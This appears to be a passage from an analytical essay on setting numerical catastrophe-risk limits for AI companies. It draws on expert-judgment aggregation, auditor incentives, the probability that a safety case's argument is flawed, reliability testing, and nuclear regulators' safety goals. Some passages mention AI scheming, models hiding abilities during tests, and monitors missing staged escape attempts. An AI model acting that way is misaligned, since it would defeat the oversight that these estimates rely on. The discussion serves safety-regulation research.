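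Colson and Cooke tested performance weights in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the resulting forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the count. The advantage comes from narrower intervals, since the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones. Both tests used the method's own scores, but an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues provides some support on a different measure. In that analysis, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

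Performance weights could change the verdict on the AI company. If the assessor who estimated 0.8% received 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the pooled estimate would be 0.93%. If the assessor who estimated 2% received the 80% weight instead, it would be 1.83%. Such lopsided weights are common. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring combination matched the best expert. The weights can also be unstable, because removing one calibration question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

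The more basic problem is that the test questions can't be about AI catastrophes, which is also true of any forecaster's track record. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task transfers to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Analysts have also rarely used the method to estimate the probabilities of yes-or-no events, which requires many more calibration questions.

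The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more direct test. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores don't help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did improve short-term accuracy, by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

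The choice of questions could also favor one side. The domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but on four AI benchmarks, the domain experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. A regulator that tested forecasters only on AI progress would therefore have given more weight to the domain experts, whose estimates of extinction risk from AI were also higher.

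Answers to questions about AI progress also tend to move together. If progress is faster than expected, a cautious forecaster may miss ten benchmark questions because of one mistake. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the standard calibration score is then too harsh on experts. In simulations with linked questions, the score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

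Cooke's method is more promising for quantities that someone will eventually measure, such as the share of staged escape attempts that a company's monitors miss. It could improve the part of a safety case that relies on estimates of those quantities.

### Choosing and paying the assessors

If the regulator uses the arithmetic mean, the company needs to change only one assessor's mind. If the company persuades the highest assessor to report anything below 1.4%, the mean falls below the 1% limit. The company would therefore pass even if she reported 1.3%, which is above the limit.

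Whoever selects the panel has even more influence. Suppose the regulator wants three assessors and these five are the only qualified candidates. The company would choose the lowest three, with a mean of 0.53%, and its critics would choose the highest three, with a mean of 1.93%. A random draw would remove the favoritism, but the verdict would still depend heavily on which three were drawn. Of the ten possible panels of three, two would pass the company if the regulator used the mean and seven if it used the median.

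Payment also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit yearly environmental audits, and they normally choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) report a two-year experiment they ran on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had an independent agency repeat some measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

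Where plants chose their own auditors, the audits were 29 percentage points more likely to show compliance than the repeat measurements were. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, and plants responded by polluting less. The same auditors reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the problem was not just a few dishonest firms.

These auditors chose their numbers to obtain a verdict. In a later version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that the auditors systematically recorded emissions as just below the legal standard when the true level was typically higher. According to the 2012 version, they lied most about the pollutants for which a violation was most likely to bring a penalty. Halting an AI company's training would be a far larger penalty than most of these, so a limit that could do so would probably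 put more pressure on its assessors.

Random assignment and central payment are therefore worth copying, although the experiment tested them only as part of a package and in one industry. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a 1% monthly risk can't be measured again the way a water sample can. A regulator could check an assessor's claims about test results or monitoring, but wouldn't detect a biased judgment about what that evidence implies. Assessors the company doesn't pay may still be biased because they hope to work there one day.

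An otherwise honest assessor can also misreport her estimate because she expects others to misreport theirs. If the 3% assessor suspects that a colleague has reported a lower estimate than he believes, she might say 6% to compensate. If the panel uses the median and she only wants the verdict to match her own view, she has no reason to do this, since 3% and 6% both count as one vote against the company. Collecting the estimates in secret makes it harder to compensate at first, but after a few months the assessors will know roughly what their colleagues usually say.

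Anonymity partly protects experts from outside pressure. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used Cooke's method and withheld the experts' names when presenting their judgments and weights. However, few people would have employee-level access to an AI company, so the company could probably guess who gave the 3% estimate. Anonymity would also prevent the public from checking the assessors for conflicts of interest.

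The regulator could have assessors explain their reasoning to each other before they give final estimates, as in a procedure earthquake engineers built for expert panels. This might show whether an outlier is more like the lottery player or the person who looked up the virus. But Hanea and Nane warn that dominant personalities and deference to prestige can distort group discussions. A persuasive colleague may also talk the 3% assessor out of a correct estimate.

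Even if every assessor is honest, the verdict can change when the panel's membership does. Suppose the assessor who estimated 3% is replaced by one who estimates 1%. The mean drops from 1.32% to 0.92%, and the company passes although nothing about it has changed. The regulator could detect this by having both assessors estimate the risk for the same month and calculating the verdict with each estimate. If the verdicts differ, the old one could stand until new evidence arrives. That would stop a company from waiting for a more lenient panel, but it would also keep a lenient first panel's verdict in place after stricter assessors join. Staggered terms would limit turnover to one assessor at a time, but one replacement is enough to reverse the verdict in this example.

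## Doubt about the safety case itself

Assessors who have all read the same safety case can agree and still be wrong if it contains a mistake. Adding more assessors, or giving more weight to those with good records, helps only if one of them finds the mistake. A regulator therefore has to allow for the chance that the argument behind a low estimate of risk is unsound.

### A probability that depends on an argument

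Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that", then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report provides only P(X | A). In their example, a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

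Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if they were all scrutinized as closely as the leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Neither figure is about risk assessments, so they are only a rough guide, but they make it hard to believe that an argument has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

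A safety case can be wrong in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, an error that checking his arithmetic would not have revealed.

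Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. A limit of 1% a month is much higher than one in a billion, but an AI safety case is probably also much more likely to be wrong than a physics paper, so the correction can still matter. Suppose a safety case calculates a monthly risk of 0.3%. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound, and she would put the monthly risk at 10% if it were. Her overall probability is 0.27% + 1%, or 1.27%, which is over the limit, so the company fails. If she thought the chance of a flaw was 5%, the total would be 0.79% and the company would pass.

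### The collider arguments

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Some worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In an influential version of this argument, physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

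That argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the episode to show that experts can overlook an important flaw. But the corrected upper limit was lower than the original, so it is also an example of a flawed argument with a true conclusion.

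Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

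*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind CERN's analysis of black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong is far larger, so it hardly matters whether the exponent is −40 or −20.

P(X | not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is for the collider. A reasonable starting point is the probability the reader would have given before seeing the argument, since a failed argument gives her little reason to change it. That probability could be very low for a collider, but many AI researchers start with an estimate of several percent or more for AI, so a failed safety case would leave them with a much higher estimate.

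One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero can barely fall any further. An estimate of 1% a month, however, could move in either direction. If a pessimistic analysis gives 3%, but an assessor would otherwise have said 0.5%, doubt about the analysis should move her estimate down from 3%.

Another objection is that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their first example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

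A second argument that doesn't rely on the first can reduce doubt about a safety case, though nobody can eliminate it. CERN's black hole analysis used three arguments. Several physical theories imply that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be evident from those made by cosmic rays. Even if both arguments failed, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

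### The worst case consistent with an assessor's confidence

An assessor may be unwilling to estimate how high the risk would be if the safety case were wrong. She might say only that she is 99% sure the probability of failure is at most 0.1%. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out the highest mean probability of failure consistent with such a statement.

Let *y* be the claimed upper limit on the failure probability and *x* the assessor's doubt about the claim. The worst case puts the failure probability at exactly *y* if the claim is true and at 100% if it is false. The mean is then

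(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With 1% doubt about a claim of 0.1%, this comes to about 1.1%. The company exceeds a 1% limit on the mean, even though the assessor is 99% sure that the risk is at most a tenth of the limit. The calculation is the same as Ord and colleagues' formula if a catastrophe is certain whenever the argument is unsound.

A stronger claim would hardly help, because even if she were 99% sure that the risk was zero, the worst case would still be 1%. To get below the limit with a claim of 0.1%, she would have to be at least 99.1% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a requirement of one failure in 100,000 demands, for which an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a claim stronger than the requirement itself. They doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

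Engineers have sometimes dealt with this problem informally, by trying to show that a system is more reliable than it needs to be and then claiming a lower reliability. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure.

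At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Under the worst-case formula, this would require 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure. Nobody had established how confident the assessors were. Later testing supported one in 1,000 with high confidence, but only after the reactor was licensed.

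Additional assumptions make the bound less severe. The next table applies the methods of Bloomfield, Bishop and their colleagues to an assessor who starts out 99% sure that the monthly risk is at most 0.1%.

| Additional assumption or evidence | Worst-case risk for the next month |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10% |
| A 50% chance that the risk is exactly zero | 1.05% |
| The true risk is at most 100 times the claimed 0.1% | 0.20% |
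| One month without a catastrophe | 0.35% |
| Twelve months without a catastrophe | 0.13% |

Believing that the system may be perfect makes little difference at first, because nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the case in which the assessor is wrong. The belief becomes more useful as evidence accumulates, because without it no amount of safe operation can bring the worst case below the original claim of 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably hold this belief about a very simple, formally verified system, which does not describe a frontier AI model.

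Limiting how wrong the claim could be helps much more. But then the company has to prove that the monthly risk cannot exceed 10%, and that proof could also be unsound.

Safe operation reduces the bound quickly because a system that is almost certain to fail will rarely get through its first use without failing. Engineers can test a reactor's shutdown software with simulated emergencies, where a failure harms nobody. But if the only available test is a month of real AI training, society has to accept the 1.1% risk to get the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional rating and improving that rating after a period of operation, as long as the risk analysis includes the more dangerous early period. This would make sense for AI if the company could start with a use in which failures would be small but still informative.

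Compounding the monthly worst case also exaggerates the risk over a longer period. At 1.1% a month, it gives 12.4% for a year. The correct worst case is 2.2%, because if the assessor is wrong, the catastrophe happens in the first month, and if she is right, the risk is 0.1% a month throughout.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 safety experts to judge a system after a presentation and several rounds of further information and discussion. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their combined distribution had a mean of about 1%. The worst-case formula would have given 10.9%, roughly ten times as high. This bound is therefore too pessimistic to use as a best estimate, at least for experts like these, but it gives assessors a good reason to state what they expect to happen if the safety case is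 wrong.

### What testing can prove

Testing is the most direct way to reduce doubt, since it can reveal a failure that the safety case overlooked. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*np*). To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 5%:

exp(−*np*) = 0.05, so *p* = 2.996 / *n*, or about 3 / *n*.

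About 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 trials. Demonstrating aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy, the expected wait is more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

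Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To give even odds of another billion failure-free hours, she needs to have already seen a billion. If she wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand, she must give close to those odds before testing begins.

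Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. They also doubt that a developer's track record can supply the missing evidence. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system will be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that it won't be. Even this calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for each new generation of AI.

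A mathematical proof can rule out some faults without testing, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini add that if a proof is wrong, the failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. A regulator relying on a proof therefore faces the same unknown as in the collider case.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that run once a second, each with a one in a million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the chance that two coincide during an hour is about one in 100 million. Otherwise, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. To test whether the errors are independent enough, engineers would have to measure how often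 two versions fail together, which is as rare as the system failure they want to rule out. In the experiments Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

The same problem limits the benefit of using several arguments in a safety case. Suppose two arguments that an AI system is safe each have a 10% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are flawed. But suppose half of each argument's risk comes from a shared assumption that the system doesn't hide its abilities during tests. The chance that both are flawed is then about 5.3%.

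More modest claims about AI can be tested. In the earlier dispute over whether a company's monitors miss 5% or 50% of escape attempts, catching all of 60 staged attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 5%. That bound would apply to real attempts only if the staged ones resembled them and the system behaved the same way after the test. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare modeling modern AI to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Past trials of such a system might reveal little about how it would behave in the next one.

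### Confidence in AI safety cases

Researchers have begun to calculate how much confidence an AI safety case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help to cyberattackers. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method that *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes as combining probabilities with checks of the argument's logic, a search for objections and a review of the remaining risks.

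Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a small fragment of the safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each of the fragment's seven components, all of which had to hold. If doubts about the components are independent, the seven confidences multiply to 0.993⁷, or 95.2%. Adding up the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about future events, and a complete safety case has many more components.

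The result depends on how the doubts are related. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the seven components. Her confidence in the conclusion is 70% if the doubts are independent, but could be as low as 65% if no two components can fail together, or as high as 95% if all of them depend on the same fact. Barrett and colleagues note that the requirements might also be easier to meet if several different arguments supported the same claim.

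They also suggest having language models act as a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities and revise them after discussion. They value this mainly because other people could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But the procedure can give a wrong answer every time, especially if the models share blind spots. The recommendation that outsiders look for flaws in the safety case seems more useful, since a company's own staff are likely to overlook some.

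Feakins and colleagues found a more basic problem in the template that Barrett and colleagues used. The template gives evidence for the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument explaining why the evidence supports that claim. An assessor can therefore say how much she trusts the test results, but she has no stated reasoning to check when she judges how well they support the claim.

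Even 95% confidence in the whole safety case might not be enough to meet a 1% limit. If a sound safety case would mean no risk, the remaining 5% doubt meets the limit only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20% when the case is unsound. Barrett and colleagues recommend reporting confidence to executives visually, but a regulator would also need to know what happens if the claim is false. Wisakanto and colleagues would have assessors choose a range covering a factor of ten instead of a single probability. A range better reflects how little the assessors know, but it clearly shows whether the limit is met only if the whole range is on one side of it.

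The required confidence also depends on how dangerous the system would be without the safety case. Suppose a company may create at most a 0.25% existential risk over its lifetime. Favorable tests have reduced an assessor's probability that its AI is scheming (pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals) to 3%, and she assumes that a scheming system would cause a catastrophe unless the company could control it. The company then needs evidence that lowers her estimate of the risk by a further factor of 12, to 0.25%. If the limit were 1%, a factor of three would be enough.

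Doubt about the controls makes the 0.25% limit harder to meet. Suppose the controls cut the risk from 3% to 0.15%, a factor of 20, if the argument for them is sound, and do nothing if it is unsound. With a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the total risk is 0.44%, so the company exceeds the limit. Even if sound controls removed the risk completely, the chance of a flaw in the argument would have to be below about 8%. With controls that effective, the 95% confidence that Barrett and colleagues used as their target would be enough, leaving a risk of 0.15%.

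According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development. But a regulator could not work out the probability that the finished argument is wrong from that evidence alone, and small differences in that probability can determine whether a company meets the limit. In the example where sound controls leave a risk of 0.15%, the company meets the 0.25% limit if the chance of a flaw is 3% but not if it is 5%.

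## Numerical safety goals for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have compared uncertain accident estimates with fixed numbers since the 1980s. The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from models of how failures and outside events combine. A common result is the core damage frequency, the estimated frequency, per reactor per year, of accidents that severely damage the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants this to be below 1 in 10,000, but a plant with an estimate of 2 in 10,000 does not have to shut down for that reason alone.

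### How the NRC chose its goals

Before 1979, US regulators judged a plant by conservative engineering rules and did not state how much risk remained at a plant that met them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy better. Its expert advisory committee proposed a first set of numerical goals in October 1980, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

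The committee expected independent analysts to reach significantly different estimates of the same risk, and designed its proposal partly to compensate for this. It gave each risk an upper limit and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours and the goal was 2. Estimates for coal pollution at the time ranged from 10 to 200. The limits and goals applied to expected values, or means. The committee also set separate numbers for melting the fuel and for releasing radioactive material after a melt, so that a plant could not rely entirely on either preventing accidents or containing them.

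The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, also favored using mean estimates. It added that if a regulator preferred more conservative estimates, the numerical limits should be higher.

The NRC published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in 1983. The revised version included a core-melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the NRC tried it out for two years without using it in licensing. When the staff compared the goals with past regulatory decisions, they found that the goals would generally have led to the same results, but this depended on how they treated the uncertainty. In 1985, the advisory committee asked for more emphasis on a mean core-melt frequency of 1 in 10,000. The next year it complained that it still saw no adequate guidance on uncertainty. It wanted best estimates instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, with the uncertainties and omissions fully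 disclosed, but conceded that nobody had worked out how such information should affect a particular decision.

In its final policy statement of August 1986, the Commission chose to use mean risk estimates to judge whether plants met its safety goals. It warned that decision-makers still needed to understand the uncertainties, many of which came from a lack of experience with severe accidents. They were to examine the physical processes that caused the most uncertainty and, where necessary, support the numbers with engineering arguments that did not depend on probabilities. The Commission did not require any particular level of confidence that a plant met the goals, so officials had to judge how much to trust the result.

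### From deaths to core damage

The 1986 policy has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and their risk to society should be no greater than, or at least comparable to, that of other ways of generating electricity. The Commission added two health objectives to make these measurable:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
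- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Analysts usually translate the two objectives into annual risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, which implies annual background risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. The drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Reducing the distance to 10 miles made the cancer objective stricter, because people farther away have less exposure and bring down the average. Neither objective depends on how many people live nearby, so a reactor near a city has to meet the same numbers as a remote one.

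Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC normally uses substitutes that are easier to calculate. For prompt deaths, the substitute is the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can effectively evacuate:

risk of prompt death = frequency of large early release × chance that such a release kills a given person nearby.

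If the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, the plant meets the objective as long as that chance is at most

0.0000005 / 0.00001 = 5%.

NRC staff proposed the limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for large early releases in 1997, because existing risk assessments suggested that it would meet the health objective without being much stricter. The same calculation for cancer uses core damage frequency. If core damage occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the cancer objective is met only if each accident has at most a 2% chance of giving a person in the area a fatal cancer. The two substitute limits are also consistent with each other if one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release.

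The core-damage figure is older than this derivation. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melting, and the Atomic Industrial Forum defended it by arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across all reactors. The Commission left the figure out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in a 1990 memorandum as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

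In 1986, the Commission had also suggested an earlier substitute for the health objectives, that a large release of any kind should be less frequent than 1 in a million per year, but it did not define "large". The staff tried for several years to find a definition, then concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Enforcing it would therefore have made the policy much stricter, when the substitute was supposed only to simplify it. The Commission ended the work.

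### Why the NRC's numbers are not limits

The legal standard for a US reactor is "adequate protection" of the public, a term the Atomic Energy Act does not define. The NRC presumes that a plant meets this standard if it complies with the regulations. In 1990, the Commission said it would use the safety goals to judge those regulations in general, not to make specific licensing decisions. It considered risk assessments too uncertain for numerical objectives to become licensing requirements. It had also said in 1986 that a risk above 0.1% of the background risk would not necessarily be significant.

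The advisory committee suggested in 1998 that the NRC add an upper limit, above which it would act immediately. Travers (2000), the NRC's executive director, recommended against this in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. He argued that the backfit rule, which governs new requirements for existing plants, already had a similar structure. Under that rule, the NRC must require any measure necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. Beyond that, it can generally require only measures that would substantially increase safety and whose benefits justify their cost.

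Travers described the goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". He proposed other changes to the policy statement, but the Commission rejected the revision in 2001, and the text has not changed since 1986.

The goals also restrict the regulator. Under the NRC's guidelines for backfits, cutting core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as a substantial improvement. A plant that is already below 1 in 10,000 can't achieve a cut that large, so it is harder for the staff to justify making it spend money on upgrades. At a workshop in 1999, a representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. That concern was reasonable, because a regulator can stop asking for improvements once a plant meets the number that defines "safe enough".

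### A licensing decision near the line

The NRC does use numbers when an operator asks to change the conditions of a plant's approval. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the NRC compares the mean increase in core damage frequency with the following guidelines.

| Increase per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | The NRC considers the change, normally without requiring a calculation of the total |
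| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers the change only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider the change |

The corresponding figures for large early releases are ten times lower. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the staff discussed using both the mean and the 90th percentile but decided on the mean alone. The mean gives officials a single number to compare with the guidelines.

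To be approved, a change that meets the guidelines must also comply with the regulations, keep sufficient safety margins and preserve defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The operator must then monitor the results.

Suppose an operator wants more time to repair a backup diesel generator while the reactor keeps running. It reports that the change would raise the core damage frequency from 97 to 99 per million reactor-years. An increase of 2 falls in the middle row of the table, so the total has to be below 100, and it narrowly is. With an error factor of 5, the median would be about 61, well below the limit, and the 95th percentile would be about 307, far above it.

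A companion document, NUREG-1855, explains how to handle uncertainty in such a case. It distinguishes between uncertainty about the inputs, about the model and about what the analysis leaves out.

The reviewer should check that 97 is a mean. Analysts often calculate a "point estimate" by putting the mean failure rate of each component into the model. This can give too low an answer when two identical pumps back each other up. If their shared failure rate is higher than expected, both pumps are more likely to fail, so the mean chance of a double failure is larger than the square of the mean failure rate. For a lognormal failure rate, it is larger by a factor of exp(σ²), or about 1.56 with an error factor of 3. If such pairs account for 20 of the 97, correcting the estimate adds about 11 and the plant no longer meets the guideline. This is a practical concern, since Siu and colleagues found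 that recent US applications typically gave no quantitative estimate of the uncertainty in their core damage frequencies.

Suppose the calculation assumes that certain pump seals survive a loss of cooling, but an equally respectable model in which they leak gives a total of 140. NUREG-1855 has the analyst repeat the calculation with the second model and report whether the conclusion changes, rather than average the results and hide the disagreement. NRC staff must then judge how credible the second model is. If the analysis omits earthquakes, the operator can use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that they would not affect the decision, or ask for a narrower change.

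The operator may be able to avoid the dispute about the total by promising to bring in a portable generator before every long repair, which might cut the increase from 2 to 0.8 per million. The NRC could then consider the request without deciding whether the total is 99 or 140, unless there were signs that it was considerably above 100. The generator would also help preserve defense in depth. The guide calls for operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, to stop them from splitting a large increase into many small ones.

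Siu and colleagues point out that the increase is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the total, because the same model produces the figures before and after the change. Disagreements about something the change does not affect cancel out. If one assessor adds 50 per million for earthquakes that would destroy the plant with or without the generator, her estimate of the increase stays the same. But if she thinks all power failures are ten times as likely, her estimate of the increase is also ten times as high, rising from 0.8 to 8.

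### The British levels and objectives

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses pairs of numbers, much as the American advisory committee first proposed. It calls the higher number the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. They are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year for the death of a member of the public, and 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for an accident that kills 100 people. Both pairs apply to the whole site, whereas the American core-damage figure applies to each reactor.

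The legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable is separate from the numbers, and an operator that refuses an improvement must show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that this duty continues even when the risk is below the objective. In practice, the regulator generally does not use its own resources to seek improvements below that point, according to Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*.

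Zheng and colleagues describe the higher number as a boundary above which operations must stop or the regulator must refuse a license, whatever the cost. Gordon and colleagues instead describe the British figures as targets that help the regulator make decisions, and say that new facilities should meet at least the basic safety levels. Gordon works for the British regulator, so the second description is probably closer to current practice.

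Two assessors can both place a plant between the two numbers and still disagree about how much its operator must spend. Suppose an improvement would halve the chance of a £50 billion accident over the next 30 years. An assessor who puts the current frequency at 1 in 100,000 per year values the improvement at £7.5 million, and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 values it at £75 million. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than ten times the benefit, both would require the improvement if it cost £50 million, but only the second would require it at £200 million.

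### Which countries have limits

Gordon and colleagues summarize a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, to which more than twenty national organizations contributed. Switzerland is the only country they list as setting a core-damage limit by law. Elsewhere, a regulator or an operator sets the number.

| Country | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 | Limit in law for existing plants |
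| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Regulator's limits |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | Regulator's objective for existing plants, limit for new ones |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | Regulator's limit |
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Regulators' objectives |
| Germany, Belgium, Spain | None | No numerical criteria from the regulator |

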